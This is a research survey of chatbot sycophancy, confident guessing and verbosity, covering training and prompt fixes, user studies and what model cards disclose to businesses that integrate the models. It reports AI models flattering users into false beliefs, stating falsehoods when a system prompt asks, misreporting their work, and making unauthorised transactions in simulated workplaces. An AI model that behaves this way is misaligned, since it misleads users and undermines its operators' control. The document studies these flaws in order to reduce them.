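Most training fixes for sycophancy try to stop the user's beliefs from influencing the model's answers. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes two earlier attempts. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on artificial questions whose correct answers did not depend on the user's opinion. Papadatos and Freedman detected signs of sycophancy inside a reward model and used them to change which answers it favoured. Both methods reduced sycophancy, but they need either a lot of generated data or access to a reward model, which a bank's software team is unlikely to have.

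Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, found a way to train a model to be less sycophantic without telling it the right answers. They asked the model the same true-or-false question many times, with the user's opinion included. Each time, the model gave an answer and predicted how often it would answer "true" in its other attempts. The main part of the reward favors answers that are more common than predicted. If 60% of the answers are "false" and the model predicted 40%, then "false" earns ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and "true" loses the same amount. A second part rewards accurate predictions. Under certain assumptions about how models form answers, they prove that a sycophantic answer earns less on average than an honest one when the number of attempts is large.

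On the true-or-false test, the share of answers that flipped under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The method did about as well as two others that train on correct answers, but it used much more computing power. This is strong evidence that training can stop a model from abandoning a plain fact. It is weaker evidence that training can stop a model from praising a bad business plan, where there is no true-or-false answer to defend.

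Developers have had less success with filtering training data. Blank and colleagues (2026) and Engels and Nanda (2026) found that models can become sycophantic even after careful filtering. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) cite both results and conclude that no training fix is yet established.

### Sycophancy: changing the prompt

The simplest outside fix is an instruction such as "Do not be sycophantic", which *SWAY* (2026) uses as part of a baseline. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a finding by Dubois and colleagues that turning the user's claim into a neutral question helps more. An integrator could automate this. When a customer writes that £1,000 on the last day will avoid the fee, the software could first ask the model when the bank waives the fee, then compare the answer with the customer's claim.

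Pulipaka and colleagues tested longer instructions on eight recent models. Another model played the user in each conversation, sending five messages and adapting its pressure to the replies. In one scenario, a worried employee pushes for help to justify manipulating test data. An automated judge checked 390 scenarios for sycophancy and 110 others for coldness, meaning that the model ignored or distorted what the user had shared, or overrode the user's choices.

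Under an ordinary system prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26 to 64% of the scenarios. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model but also made them all colder. The researchers then wrote a balanced prompt that kept the accuracy rules and asked for proportionate warmth, and tried it on four models, including these two.

| Model | System prompt | Sycophancy | Coldness |
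|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Balanced | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |

The accuracy-first prompt did not make models needlessly stubborn in this test. With either that prompt or the ordinary one, no model refused to change its position when the user produced good evidence. But the accuracy-first prompt did make some replies too cold, and about half of those failures were severe. Some coldness may be acceptable when a customer asks about a bank fee, but it probably isn't when a bereaved customer is closing a parent's account.

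The balanced prompt looks like the better choice for most products, but its results are a best case because the researchers adjusted it by hand to do well on the same rules the judge applied.

These results show that the lab's choices matter most to integrators who add no fix of their own. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 37 percentage points more often than GPT-6 Astra with the ordinary prompt, but only about 4 points more often with the accuracy-first prompt. The results can't show whether training or prompting works better, because the studies used different models and tests.

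A good prompt may also be much cheaper to share than to write. In the earlier invented example of 5,000 integrators, each safeguard cost £1,000 a year and halved the harm from sycophancy. The balanced prompt cut failures by about half or more on all four models, so it was reasonable to assume a halving. Suppose the lab writes and tests the prompt once, and each integrator can adopt it for £100. Leaving aside the lab's own cost, the total falls to £5.45 million, compared with £5.96 million if the lab only retrains the model. Doing both brings it to £4.48 million, less than any option in the earlier table. Sharing the prompt would fail if most integrators never heard of it, or if wording suited to a bank made a tutoring app worse.

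### Verbosity: paying for length and correcting for it

Preference training can turn raters' mild taste for longer answers, described earlier, into a strong habit in the assistant. A reward model typically learns scores whose difference matches the log-odds that raters prefer one answer to another. If raters choose the longer of two equally correct answers 60% of the time, the reward model will score the longer one higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training pushes the assistant towards higher scores on every question, so it may pad far more than 60% of its answers.

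Padding can also make guessing worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that rewarding a model for length and confidence, rather than accuracy, shifts it towards detailed fabrications. The bank's chatbot had more room to invent details in four paragraphs than it would have had in one sentence.

Length-corrected training subtracts the part of an answer's score that length alone explains. In the example, the lab would take 0.41 off the longer answer, and the two would tie. If the extra text were a useful step that 80% of raters preferred, its advantage would be ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and the longer answer would still win after the deduction. The correction removes the reward for padding without making every answer short. It does not determine how much explanation a particular product needs, but an integrator can set that with a brevity instruction or, in some APIs, a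 verbosity setting.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned three models to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The fine-tuned models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This suggests that a lab can make a model more concise without making it less reliable, although the training also changed tone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of brevity.

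In the same study's main experiment, longer answers were slightly more accurate, with 0.32 percentage points fewer errors for every 100 extra characters. If that relationship held when an integrator shortened the answers, cutting 300 characters from each answer would add about one error per 100 answers. It may not hold, because answer length also varies with the difficulty of the question. Zhang and colleagues, cited earlier, found that wordy answers were often less accurate. Some answers are long because the question needs several steps, and others because the model is unsure.

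An instruction to be brief does the most harm when it stops a model from working through the steps to an answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number. In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The models differ in more than the length of their output, but the example suggests that integrators should shorten the text the customer reads without cutting the model's reasoning. A bank can check this by running the same hundred questions at each setting and counting characters and errors.

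### When an integrator makes a flaw worse

The bank's marketing team might want its chatbot to sound friendlier. Ibrahim and colleagues tested how that could affect accuracy. They took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style while keeping the facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o.

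The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of test questions, which covered medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad. The cold versions of three of the models showed no such increase, so it is unlikely that fine-tuning itself caused the extra mistakes.

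An integrator could easily miss this problem. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The bank would have to test the chatbot with mistaken and unhappy customers to find it.

Integrators can use these methods too. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service, and the other four models have downloadable weights. A system prompt asking for warmth also reduced accuracy, though by less than fine-tuning and not on every task. When the question included a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another. Newer models may lose less accuracy than these five, which date from 2024. Warmth also doesn't always reduce accuracy. The balanced prompt in the study by Pulipaka and colleagues asked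 for warmth and still reduced sycophancy, perhaps because it also told the model to hold its position under pressure.

Fine-tuning also affects who must test the model. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) explains that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it can't simply be removed like a filter. Lin recommends retesting a fine-tuned model for lost abilities. If the bank fine-tunes its chatbot to be warmer, the lab's published error rates no longer describe the model customers use, and only the bank can measure the new ones.

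*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces sycophancy to preference data, automated judges and the personal details that a product stores about its users, and it recommends a different remedy for each. The lab would have to audit its data and judges. But if the bank had built the memory feature, it would have to stop a customer's stored opinions from influencing the chatbot's answers.

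### From the laboratory to a real product

These failure rates don't measure how often real customers will receive a bad answer, because Pulipaka and colleagues designed their scenarios to provoke sycophancy. They wrote two versions of each scenario, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on only one, they kept that one. This makes the test harder than ordinary use and particularly unfair to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was also one of the eight models they compared. On the other hand, the conversations were short, in English and limited to text. A chatbot that talks with a customer for months, or moves money on the customer's behalf, could fail in ways that five messages don't reveal.

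The retrieval experiment used cleaner documents than most businesses have. Do Rosario and colleagues collected one document for each question, and nearly all of those documents contained the answer. A bank may have three versions of its fee schedule, one of them out of date, and a model that accurately repeats the old one will mislead the customer without inventing anything.

Ibrahim and colleagues think their results could understate or overstate the effect. Companion apps may train on much more intimate conversations than the study did, which could make the effect worse. But real users may rarely combine a sad remark, a false belief and a factual question in one message, and large labs have more sophisticated training methods.

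Test results also go out of date when models are updated without notice, as mentioned earlier, and when businesses change their own documents and prompts, as Chaturvedi and colleagues note. Integrators therefore have to repeat their tests after each change they know about.

The largest unknown is often how many customers run into the flaw. Suppose 1,000 of the bank's customers a year tell the chatbot something false about the fee, and a better prompt cuts the share of them the chatbot agrees with from 27% to 8%, preventing 190 bad answers. If half of those 190 customers would have acted on the answer and lost £10, the prompt saves them £950 a year, just under the £1,000 it costs in the invented example. If 2,000 customers do this, it saves £1,900 and is clearly worth having. The bank could find out by giving the new prompt to a random half of its customers for a few months and comparing how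 many in each half pay a fee they had asked how to avoid. The lab could not run that comparison alone, because it never sees who was charged.

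## Experiments and surveys on what end users can do

Experiments give only limited support to the idea that users who know chatbots flatter and guess can protect themselves from the flaws that developers and deployers leave unfixed. Users can handle overly long answers fairly well, and training can improve the questions they ask. But knowing that a chatbot may be sycophantic protects them much less than one might expect.

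### How flattering advice affects people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The experiments tested the effects of approving of whatever the user has done, a broader kind of sycophancy than agreeing with a false claim. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. Participants in all three then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

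| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These figures compare a flattering version of GPT-4o with a critical one. In the preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told the first to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the second to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical version pushing people towards an apology. A neutral version might have separated the effect of flattery from that of criticism, but participants often took neutral replies as approval. The flattering version was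 realistic in that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it. They also called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. In the second experiment, people who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than people who believed a human had, but it influenced them just as much. The effects persisted when Cheng and colleagues controlled for personality, demographics and familiarity with AI, which suggests that experienced users are not immune.

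In an international survey by Coelho and Hale, cited in Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini with different system prompts. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model was right 82% of the time with a prompt that put accuracy first, 60% with no added prompt and 9% with a strongly flattering prompt. Nearly 400 people then used one of these versions, or a mildly flattering one, to discuss policy or get feedback on an email. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and their ratings of the strongly flattering version did not differ significantly from those of the version with no added prompt.

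Flattery did less harm here than in the experiments on personal disputes. The version people used did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions or how good their finished emails were. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Flattery may also matter less when the subject is a ban on single-use plastics than when it is the user's own behaviour.

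### How a rational user can come to believe something false

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even someone who is neither vain nor lazy in their thinking, so these results need not be due to either fault. They wanted to explain cases in which people became certain of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. In their mathematical model, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe, which they are. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

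1. The user states an opinion. If they think it 70% likely that vaccines are dangerous, they say so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two facts, such as news reports. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks a fact that supports what the user just said. In one version of the model, it invents a fact if it needs to.
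4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot picked at random.

An alarming fact is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (0.6/0.4), so each one multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and each reassuring fact divides them by 1.5. A user who starts at 50% and hears three alarming facts in a row becomes 77% sure that vaccines are dangerous. If the alarming facts outnumber the reassuring ones by 12, the user is more than 99% sure.

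An impartial chatbot reports an alarming fact 40% of the time whatever the user says, so the user usually drifts towards the truth. Now take a chatbot that always flatters but never lies. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it can report an alarming fact unless both of its facts are reassuring, so it does so with probability 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If the user says that they are safe, it reports an alarming fact only when it has nothing else, with probability 0.4², or 16%. For a user who believes in the danger with probability q, the chance that the next fact is alarming is

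0.16 + 0.48q

The chance that the next fact strengthens the false belief is 40% at q = 0.5, the same as for the impartial chatbot, but 53% at q = 0.77. Once the user is more than about 71% sure of the false belief, the next fact is more likely to strengthen it than to weaken it, even though the chatbot has said nothing untrue. A stronger belief also makes the user more likely to voice it again.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Very few did with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that flattered in every reply and could invent facts. Limiting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate, but even one that flattered in one reply out of ten misled significantly more users than an impartial one. A bank that gives its chatbot accurate documents may therefore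 still have a problem with sycophancy.

They then simulated a user who has been warned that the chatbot may flatter or invent facts. This user starts with no idea how often it does so, and estimates the rate from its replies while also working out whether vaccines are safe. The warning helped a great deal. If the chatbot flattered in most of its replies, the user soon noticed and stopped relying on it. But a chatbot that flattered in 10 to 50% of replies still misled more warned users than an impartial one. Among warned users, a chatbot that flattered by selecting true facts did more harm than one that invented them, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

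In the version with invented facts, a lab that cut flattery from 80% of replies to 40% could therefore leave warned users at more risk of false certainty, because they would start to trust the chatbot again. They would also learn the truth more often, so this isn't a reason to keep a model sycophantic. But a warning suited to one model may work worse on its successor.

A formal model like this can show that careful reasoning and a warning are not always enough, but it can't be used to estimate how many real people a chatbot will mislead, because Chandra and colleagues chose plausible numbers rather than measuring them. Their simulated user also has no doctor, friend or search engine to consult, whereas the bank's customer could read the fee schedule. They call their ideal reasoner an upper bound on how well people can resist, which is a little too strong, because someone who ignored the chatbot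 completely would learn nothing from it but would resist it better.

### Warnings, expressions of doubt and lessons

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on 2,610 people. Each discussed a real dispute with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. About a quarter saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first said that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

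The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels reduced people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their wish to use it again by 0.11 to 0.15. But neither label reliably changed how much people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

Labels may still have a small benefit. For the strongest label, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on participants' feeling of being in the right ran from a fall of 0.20 standard deviations to a rise of 0.02. Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so the trial cannot show how much of the harm a benefit of that size would undo. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that labels may do little because they change what people think of the chatbot without changing how understood it makes them feel. People also tend to accept that a bias affects others while doubting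 that it affects them.

Expressing doubt in the answer itself seems more promising. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which users accepted fewer wrong answers when the model used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the wording. It also reports that showing sources helped people accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones, while explanations made them trust both kinds more. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) concludes from earlier research that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance.

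Specific expressions of doubt show readers which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong. A permanent warning banner leaves the reader to check all 100 or none. If the model instead marks 20 answers as uncertain, including 8 of the wrong ones, the reader can catch those 8 by checking only 20. This works only if the answers marked as uncertain tend to be the wrong ones, so the user's ability to check still depends on how the lab trains the model.

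Lessons on how chatbots work can change how people use them. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% for pupils who had not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. They were also better at judging whether the answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

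These results come from only 116 pupils, and the school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop also didn't cover sycophancy or checking facts against outside sources, so the study supports teaching people to ask better questions but doesn't show that they will then notice flattery. In a trial by Puppart and Aru, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

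More suspicion of AI isn't always better. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for quizzes, found that students ignored correct advice and got the answer wrong in 14.6% of cases, and followed incorrect advice to a wrong answer in about 4%. The second figure may be low because ChatGPT was seldom wrong, so it doesn't show that students were good at spotting errors. But a warning that made them distrust everything ChatGPT told them could easily have caused more wrong answers than it prevented.

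Teaching users also requires good information about the model. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching people about AI systems' limits, but notes that a score of 85% on a standard knowledge test means little to an ordinary user. It suggests simpler summaries of how a model is likely to perform. A bank customer, for example, would learn more from being told that the bank's chatbot gets one fee question in fifty wrong.

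### Asking the question differently

The easiest defence for users is not to tell the chatbot what they believe. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, this would break the loop, because the chatbot would have no user opinion to support when choosing which facts to present. The earlier finding that neutral questions reduce sycophancy in language models also supports this approach. The bank's customer, for example, could ask when the bank waives the fee.

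People ask neutral questions when they are unsure, but the customer thought they knew the rule. Neutral questions are even harder to ask about personal disputes, because the way someone tells the story usually reveals which side they are on. A user could describe the same conflict from each person's point of view, as Naveed and Fain did to test their models. If the chatbot sides with the storyteller both times, its support is weak evidence that the user is right.

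Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, recommend asking for the strongest competing arguments, for primary sources, and for a statement of where experts disagree. This advice is sensible, but they did not test it. Naveed and Fain's results with an accuracy-first prompt suggest that standing instructions can help, and some chatbots let users save their own. However, the researchers wrote that prompt themselves, and participants liked its results least, so few users may write a similar one or keep using it. There is still little evidence on prompts that ordinary people write for themselves.

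### What users notice and whom they blame

For *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), Shi, Xiao and colleagues interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about chatbot "dark patterns", meaning behaviour that manipulates or deceives, whether or not anyone designed it to. Participants compared 11 pairs of replies without being told that one reply in each pair was manipulative and the other neutral. Nearly all recognised unrequested product recommendations as manipulative, but only 19 noticed padding and 17 noticed excessive flattery. The flattery count is rough, since another part of the paper implies 25. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were not clearly better at recognising manipulation.

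Many participants who missed the padding took it for thoroughness, and many who missed the flattery took it for politeness. Some changed their minds only when they compared the two replies, which users outside an experiment can't do because they see only one. In one scenario, a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. One participant found this heart-warming, then read the more responsible reply and felt "deceived by the first answer".

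When participants recognised manipulation, they still preferred the manipulative reply in 18% of cases, and in 32% of those involving flattery. One described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Others wanted to resist but doubted they could do much beyond giving up the chatbot.

Participants blamed different parties for different behaviours. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 people blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it produced doubtful academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six blamed the user for being taken in by flattery, because they thought users should be more sceptical. One participant said that a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area". If many people feel this way, a warning could reduce the blame a company receives without reducing the harm. But these were young, frequent users, many of whom studied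 computing, and only a representative survey could show what the wider public thinks.

### When checking is the user's job

The case for user responsibility is strongest for professionals. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents has the training and the databases to check them, charges the client for that work, and signs the document. Courts have punished lawyers who filed invented citations. If checking 20 citations takes an hour and one invented case could defeat the client's argument, the lawyer should spend the hour, however good the model is. Germani and Spitale add that users are responsible for what they ask. Someone who tells a model to "demonstrate" a conclusion they have already reached can't present the result as an objective analysis.

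Most customers in the earlier invented example, by contrast, would be right not to check the answers they get. Wrong answers cost people who asked about the fee an average of 20p. If finding and reading the fee schedule takes five minutes, checking is worthwhile only for someone who values their time at less than £2.40 an hour. Customers also can't save effort by checking only the bad answers, because a sycophantic answer agrees with what they already believe and gives them no reason to doubt it.

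Germani and Spitale accept that responsibility is shared, and that more of it falls on the system's design when users lack the relevant knowledge. For example, the bank could display the actual fee rule beside the chatbot's answer, which would cut the customer's checking time from five minutes to a few seconds.

Users are much better placed to deal with verbosity than with undeserved agreement. Even those who mistake padding for thoroughness can see how long an answer is, and they know better than the lab how much detail they wanted. They can skim the answer or ask for one sentence, although doing so every time is a nuisance and they may miss a false claim when they skim. It is harder for them to tell whether a chatbot's agreement is deserved, because that depends on facts that may not be on the screen.

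## What model cards tell integrators about known flaws

An integrator can plan around a flaw only if it knows how often the flaw occurs and under what conditions. Developers share this information mainly in a *model card* or *system card*, a public description of a model's uses, test results and limitations. Cards in 2026 are often long and candid, but a bank would find little in them to help it set up a chatbot that answers questions about fees.

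### From two pages to two hundred

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to release each model with a page or two on what it is for, what it is not for, how they tested it and what cautions apply. Above all, the card should give results for different groups and circumstances rather than one average. One example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates by age and gender, so a buyer who planned to use it on pensioners' photographs could look up the error rate for older people.

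Integrators ask a chatbot model to do almost anything, so its documentation has more to cover than a smile detector's. As models became more capable, labs also began testing how people might misuse them, and the documents grew. They are now often called system cards because they also cover the safeguards around the model. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 was about 60 pages long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. Mythos has the same weights as Fable but fewer restrictions, and only vetted customers can use it.

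Most of the extra pages cover subjects other than flattery, guessing or padding. Anthropic devotes about 31 pages to catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, 27 to the model's own welfare and roughly one to factual hallucinations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives hallucinations about a page. This makes sense if the aim is to explain why a lab thinks a model is safe to release, but it is less convenient for integrators, who may also have to look for flaws in unlikely places. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that its November model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", meaning that it misjudged how original ideas were. The finding comes from tests of biological threats, which a bank's software team has no reason to read.

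Google's cards are closer to the original format. Google DeepMind writes in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it hopes more information will help developers build responsible products. But Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' limitations. Google said the card was "forthcoming".

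### What the cards report about each flaw

The table covers the parts of recent cards that an integrator would probably read first: Anthropic's executive summaries, OpenAI's sections on hallucinations and health, and the paragraph on known limitations in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*.

| Flaw | Model | Named | Measured | Compared with earlier models | Advice for integrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
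| Sycophancy | Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra | No | No | No | None |
| Sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | No | No | None |
| Confident guessing | Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Confident guessing | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Confident guessing | Gemini 3.8 Flash | In a phrase | No | No | None |
| Verbosity | Claude Fable 5.1 | No | No | No | None |
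| Verbosity | GPT-6 Astra | Yes, in health answers | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verbosity | Gemini 3.8 Flash | As extra token use | No | No | A hint that higher effort settings use more |

Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6 in its card for Claude Sonnet 5, but qualifies this with a remark about "wet blanket" replies. These may be a side effect similar to the coldness that Pulipaka and colleagues found when their prompt put accuracy first. OpenAI's chapters on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour have no section on sycophancy, although OpenAI does test for a related problem, emotional reliance on the chatbot.

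Google's paragraph on Gemini 3.8 Flash mentions hallucinations, slow responses and the model's knowledge cutoff, but not sycophancy. Yet in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the model was sycophantic far more often than GPT-6 Astra under an ordinary system prompt. Google may not have had such figures when it released the model, but an integrator would want them, because they suggest that it especially needs a careful prompt.

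Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that ask it to state falsehoods, if it judges the falsehoods fairly harmless. If a bank's marketing team wrote a prompt claiming that the bank had the lowest fees in the country, the model might repeat this to customers even if it knew the claim was false. The integrator can prevent the harm from this flaw by keeping false claims out of the system prompt.

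Without access to documents or a search tool, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and Anthropic puts its net accuracy slightly below its predecessor's, within the margin of error. Whether the two models perform equally well for an integrator depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose that out of 100 questions the old model got 50 right and 10 wrong, and the new one gets 55 right and 16 wrong. Right answers minus wrong ones fall from 40 to 39, but for a bank that counts each wrong answer three times, the score falls from 20 to 7.

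An integrator can do this calculation only if the lab publishes separate rates for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini answered 22% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, got 26% wrong and left 52% unanswered.

OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It counts how often Astra makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. Astra makes "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that the rates are much higher than in normal use, because it chose conversations where models tend to go wrong. An integrator can use the test to help choose between two OpenAI models, but not to estimate how many customers will receive a wrong answer.

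OpenAI had given a more usable figure for GPT-5 in 2025. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the share of answers in ordinary ChatGPT use that contained at least one major false claim. The share was 4.8% for the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, 11.6% for the main version and 20.6% for the older GPT-4o.

The best measurement of verbosity is in OpenAI's health chapter. HealthBench Professional scores a model's answers for clinicians against a list of criteria, so longer answers have more chances to earn points. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, which lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8.

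On this test, Astra writes about 17% less than GPT-5.5 but barely less than GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't show how much of the remaining text is unnecessary. Launch announcements are even vaguer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results with fewer output tokens, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers find the models communicate more clearly.

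The Fable announcement gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so an integrator can work out the cost of padding. If 20,000 answers each contained 300 unnecessary tokens, the bank would pay an extra $240 a year. At that volume, the customers' time probably matters more than the money.

### The conditions behind the numbers

An integrator whose set-up differs from the lab's may get very different results. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the reasoning version of GPT-5 has an error rate of 1.0% on FActScore, a test that asks for biographies. With web browsing off, the rate is 3.7%, according to *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. A bank that read only the first chart and gave its chatbot no search tool would expect about a quarter of the error rate shown in the second.

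Test results can also depend on the effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest settings, because most people use those, and its capability tests at the highest. A product that uses one setting may therefore not achieve both sets of results.

System prompts also differ. All of OpenAI's own products include a standard prompt that discourages the model from misreporting its work, but OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for this deception without it. A bank writes its own prompt, so these tests should be more relevant to it than tests of ChatGPT would be. But OpenAI's API customers may have to work out for themselves a fix that OpenAI already has. In one test, OpenAI checked whether the model admitted that a search tool it needed wasn't available. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

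Anthropic is unusually clear about the limits of its tests. In its behavioural audit, one model conducts about 4,100 sessions with the model being tested, and a judge model scores the transcripts on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the scenarios do not match real use. Most scenarios are in English, and few are very long. A bank could use the audit to choose between Claude models but would still have to measure any known flaw in its own product.

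Most practical advice is in documents other than model cards. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for integrators, is arranged by symptom, so a team whose chatbot takes too long over easy requests can go straight to the advice on effort settings. It lists topics such as progress updates and final reports, but not sycophancy or guessing. Google Cloud lists overconfidence and hallucination as limitations of Gemini in its product documentation. Google's model cards can also refer readers to other cards, as when Google DeepMind (2026) directs them to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for the limitations of a robotics model released in July 2026.

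OpenAI's card has one table that pairs a flaw with a fix. In simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of relevant tests. Instructions on when to ask the user for approval reduced the rate to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. An integrator can see that the instructions work and that the older model needs them more. A similar table for sycophancy, with and without a recommended prompt, would be far more useful to a bank than a statement that the model has improved.

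### How open the companies are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure about the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Seven companies prepared reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six. Companies could respond to their scores and disclose more before the final results.

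| Year | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

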